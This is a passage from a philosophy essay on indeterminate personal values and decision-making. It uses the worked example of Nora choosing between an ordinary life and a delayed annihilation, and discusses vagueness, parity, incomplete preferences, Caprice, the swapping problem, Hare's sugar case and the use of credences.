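We can treat a person's values in the same way. We give her a set of admissible utility functions instead of a single one. The admissible functions are all those that fit the facts about her equally well. A claim about her values is determinately true if it holds on every function in the set, and determinately false if it holds on none. We don't assign credences to the functions, because there is no fact about which one is correct.

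Suppose every k from 0 to 0.01 is admissible for Nora. The table shows the scores for her original two options, and the scores if the extras in the ordinary life are worth 0.7 of a good year instead of 0.6.

| k | Ordinary life, 0.6 extra | Ordinary life, 0.7 extra | 100-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 10.65 | 10.75 | 10.55 |
| 0.0065 | 10.665 | 10.765 | 10.715 |
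| 0.01 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |

The ordinary life with 0.6 extra beats the delay only if k is below 0.006. Some admissible functions have k below that and others have it above, so she doesn't determinately prefer either. The same is true if the extra is raised to 0.7, which moves the threshold to 0.007. She does determinately prefer the 0.7 life to the 0.6 life. She would also determinately prefer an ordinary life to the delay if the ordinary life's extras were worth more than one good year.

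It is indeterminate whether Nora has any terminal wish to delay annihilation, because the set includes 0. If the set ran from 0.002 to 0.01 instead, she would determinately have one, though its weight would be indeterminate. To represent indeterminacy about what she wants to delay, we could include functions that measure T differently. Some would count the years until a certain animal permanently loses consciousness, and others the years until nobody has her memories.

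The set is still probably more precise than the facts are. If nothing about Nora makes her k exactly 0.006, it is hard to see what would make 0.01 admissible and 0.0101 inadmissible. So we should treat the ends of the range as approximate too.

### Vagueness, parity and incompleteness

If Nora were just indifferent between the 0.6 life and the delay, adding a tenth of a good year to the ordinary life would make her prefer it. The Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) explains this test using an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Someone who prefers neither a career in law nor one in philosophy might still prefer neither if the law firm offered slightly more money. She has no settled rate for trading what she likes about one career against what she likes about the other. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) adds that this state can be turbulent, a kind of "tortured ambivalence".

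John Broome thinks such cases involve vagueness in the phrase "better than". He asks us to imagine gradually improving one option while the other stays the same. If there were a middle range in which neither was better, its edges would surely be vague. At the lower edge, it would be false that the improving option was better, but not quite false that the unchanged option was. Broome thinks this asymmetry would be enough to make the unchanged option better, so the edge couldn't be vague. He concludes that it is indeterminate which option is better in the middle range. Critics reply that an option can fail to be definitely worse without being better.

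Chang thinks the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is obviously more creative, then imagines a series of slightly better sculptors ending with Michelangelo. It seems that no small improvement could make two comparable artists incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is more creative and they aren't exactly equal. This argument is less secure than it looks, because similar reasoning would prove that nobody goes bald by losing one hair at a time.

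Nora may also have no preference between the two futures and not be indifferent either, which is what people usually mean by calling her preferences incomplete. The same set of functions can describe this, but we have to read it differently. If her preference is vague, then "she prefers the ordinary life, prefers the delay or is indifferent" is true, because one of the three holds on every function, although nothing settles which. If her preferences are incomplete, that sentence is false. She prefers one future to another only if it scores higher on every function, and here neither does. Strictly speaking, there is then a fact about her preferences, which is that she prefers neither future and is not indifferent.

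Parity is a claim about which options are better, so it bears more on what is worth wanting than on what Nora wants. *Hard Choices Made Harder*, by contrast, describes ambivalence as a state of a person's desires, which may match her beliefs about what is better but are distinct from them. Two careers could be on a par even if a particular graduate definitely preferred one.

Whether vagueness or incompleteness describes Nora better depends on why the facts don't settle what she values. If she has never weighed a later death against anything else, it is natural to say she has no preference. If some of her habits and feelings fit a k of 0.002 and others a k of 0.009, vagueness is the better description.

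Chang objects that vagueness can't explain why hard choices trouble us. If a man is borderline bald, we can call him bald or not as we please and think no more about it, but hardly anyone would choose a career that way. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, replies that indeterminacy can make a choice troubling in the way Chang describes even when no values conflict. This seems right in Alpha's case. He cares about only one thing, but he could still agonise over the broker's offer because so much depends on it.

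### Choosing when nothing settles the answer

The most permissive rule, which Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, lets a person choose any option that is best on at least one admissible function. If Nora is offered the 0.6 life or the delay, she may take either. If the 0.7 life is also available, she may not take the 0.6 life, because it is no longer best on any function.

The rule can forbid compromises. When Nora didn't know whether her k was 0 or 0.01, the 50-year coma with 0.4 extra had the highest average, although it wasn't the best option on either hypothesis. If 0 and 0.01 are instead the only admissible values, the rule forbids that option. If every value between them is also admissible, the rule allows it, because it is the best option when k is between 0.004 and 0.008.

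Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, accepts that the rule forbids such compromises. He imagines a patient whom doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. If they don't know whether he is alive, the cheap treatment may be a sensible hedge. If it is indeterminate whether he is alive, the rule forbids the cheap treatment, because the expensive one is best if he counts as alive and no treatment is best if he counts as dead. The reasoning is that a hedge protects against being wrong, and here nobody can be wrong. That is a fair point about the patient, but Nora might reasonably like the 50-year coma because it gives her some of each thing that attracts her.

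Being best on one function may not be enough to justify a choice either. Williams suggests that it at least protects the chooser from criticism, since a critic would have to favour another function just as arbitrarily. Bales (2017) gives a counterexample to two earlier accounts of when it is acceptable to choose an option whose permissibility is indeterminate, and offers two new accounts.

### The swapping problem

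A series of choices raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose Nora has the 0.7 life and can trade it for the delay. She may accept, because the delay is better if k is above 0.007. Suppose she can then trade the delay for the 0.6 life. She may accept that too, because the 0.6 life is better if k is below 0.006. She has now swapped the 0.7 life for the 0.6 life and lost a tenth of a good year, whatever her k is.

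No single value of k makes both swaps improvements, but the rule permits both because it lets her use one function for the first choice and another for the second.

One reply is to apply the rule to whole sequences of choices, as Weatherson does. Ending with the delay is best on some functions and keeping the 0.7 life is best on others, but ending with the 0.6 life isn't best on any. So Nora should choose a plan that is best on some function and stick to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice".

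On this reply, what Nora may do now depends on what she did earlier. A woman with the same values who had started with the delay could have swapped it for the 0.6 life without breaking any rule, but Nora may not, even though she now has the same two options. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* rejects essentially historical requirements of this kind and proposes alternatives to Williams's theory. However, Nora's memory is part of her present state, and she can see that the second swap would complete a loss, which seems a good enough reason to refuse it.

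Remembering what she has turned down isn't always enough to avoid a loss. Suppose she starts with the 0.6 life and knows that if she swaps it for the delay, someone will offer her the 0.7 life. If she considers only the first swap, she may refuse it and miss the 0.7 life. According to the LessWrong discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, someone who follows a rule like Caprice has to look ahead to avoid this kind of loss. People can do that when they know which offers are coming, but nobody can plan for every offer they might receive.

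Williams therefore proposes that people keep a running record. Whenever someone makes a choice that is best on only some of the functions, she stops using the others. Once Nora swaps the 0.7 life for the delay, she may use only values of k above 0.007, so she has to refuse the 0.6 life. She avoids the loss without planning ahead.

He offers two interpretations of the record. It might only be bookkeeping that keeps Nora's choices consistent while her values stay as indeterminate as before, or she might really make up her mind when she chooses. Adam Elga objects to a similar proposal about beliefs because it has them change without new evidence. Desires don't need evidence in the same way, and Carlsmith and Schmidtz have given reasons to think that people can partly choose their values. But if choosing settles her values, accepting one swap on a whim would rule out a k of 0 and give Nora a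 definite terminal wish to delay her annihilation. That is hard to believe, so the bookkeeping interpretation fits casual choices better, while the second fits choices that someone has thought about and means to live by.

Elga also found a puzzle for people who expect to choose at random. Williams explores the idea that someone in Alpha's position should choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of functions on which it is best. Suppose Alpha has a 50% chance of investing, and the broker will pay him a few dollars, worth 1, to decide in five minutes instead of now. He should obviously wait, since he will have the same options and a little more money. But if he is Omega, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 from investing now. If he isn't, waiting is worth 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × −90 + 1 = −94, which is worse than the −90 from refusing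 now. Waiting isn't the best option in either case, so the permissive rule seems to forbid it.

Williams answers that Alpha should compare complete plans. The best plan includes waiting whether or not he is Omega. If he is, the best plan is to wait and then invest, which yields 101; otherwise, it is to wait and then refuse, which yields −89.

Williams finds one consequence of this answer both intriguing and puzzling. If the broker offers Alpha the same few dollars to settle the matter by tossing a coin, the values are again 56 and −94. But Alpha now has no later choice to plan for, so the rule forbids the toss, even though it gives him the same chances as waiting and choosing at random. Williams points out that someone who tosses a coin hasn't taken a side, so the record doesn't protect him from reversing the investment later at a loss.

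### Taking the sugar

Hare describes a choice in which people without settled preferences can respond sensibly to a small improvement, though the swapping problem might suggest they can't. In a version for Nora, a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the 0.6 life and which contains the delay. She doesn't see the result. Someone then adds a tenth of a good year to whatever is in the left envelope, and Nora has to choose an envelope.

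A simple argument for the left envelope is that each envelope is equally likely to contain either future, and the left one has a bonus. Its expected utility is 10.4 + 60k and the right one's is 10.3 + 60k, so the left is better by 0.1 on every admissible function.

But suppose she could look inside. If the left envelope held the ordinary life, she would be comparing the 0.7 life with the delay and would have no determinate preference. If it held the delay, she would be comparing the delay plus 0.1 with the 0.6 life, and would again have no determinate preference, because the delay plus 0.1 is better only if k is above 0.005. Since she knows she would have no determinate preference in either case, it may seem strange for her to have one now.

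Hare advises taking the bonus. That seems right, because having no preference after looking is different from judging the envelopes equal. The left envelope would still be a permissible choice whatever she saw, so she has no reason to give up the bonus. However, *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses related reasoning to show that no decision theory for ambivalent people can satisfy all of a small group of plausible conditions, so any solution to the puzzle must reject at least one of them.

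In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley returns to sequences of choices, using the example of someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari. He argues that a person can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, but that the relation between what she prefers and what she may choose is then more complicated than philosophers usually assume. The swapping problem supports this, because Nora may choose the delay over the 0.7 life, or the 0.6 life over the delay, but being permitted to make either choice doesn't mean she prefers what she chooses.

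### Why not use credences anyway?

Nora could avoid all these complications by spreading her credence evenly over the admissible values of k. She would then choose as if k were 0.005. This means she would prefer the ordinary life whenever its extras were worth more than half a good year, and she would never lose by swapping.

But this would make her preferences look more definite than they are. Raising the extras from 0.49 to 0.51 of a good year would reverse her choice, even though we introduced the set because small improvements didn't settle it. Credences also imply that there is something to learn. If there is no fact about Nora's k, she would gain nothing by giving up the ten weeks of good life she was willing to give up to learn it. The woman who lived through a slightly bad year to learn whether she valued survival would also lose that reason for doing so.

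There is also more than one way to spread credence evenly. Suppose the admissible values of k run from 0.002 to 0.01, so that 100 to 500 years of delay are worth one good year. Spreading credence evenly over k gives an average k of 0.006, while spreading it evenly over the number of years gives about 0.004. If the ordinary life has 0.5 extra, she should choose the delay on the first calculation and the ordinary life on the second. Someone who is unsure what she values might have evidence that favours one way, but if there is no fact about what she values, there is nothing for such evidence to be about. The scale problem also arises if the functions differ in more than k.

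Williams has a better argument for using credences in Alpha's case. He supposes that Parfit was right to scale Alpha's concern by the strength of his psychological connection to Omega, and that Lewis was right that survival is what matters. On Parfit's calculation, investing is worth −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40. If Alpha cares about survival and has a credence of C that he is Omega, investing is worth −100 + 200C. The two calculations agree only if C is 0.7, the share of thresholds on which he survives. So Alpha's credence should match that share, even though he has nothing left to discover.

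This conflicts with the permissive rule, which excludes averaging. But Williams thinks indeterminacy may call for different attitudes in different cases, so he needn't treat them all the same way. The argument about Alpha relies on psychological connections having a measurable strength that determines how much Alpha should care. Nora has no comparable basis for deciding how much weight to give each admissible k, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

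Someone who isn't sure whether there is a fact can defend using credences more easily. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nate Soares holds that there are facts about what people care about, and that people don't yet know most of them. But he doubts that some questions about value have objective answers, such as whether a mind matters more if someone runs two copies of it. Nora could be 50% confident that she has a definite k, either 0 or 0.01. Investigating would then be worth about half as much to her as before, or roughly five weeks of good life. But if she looked carefully and found nothing, she couldn't easily tell whether she had missed the answer or there was none.
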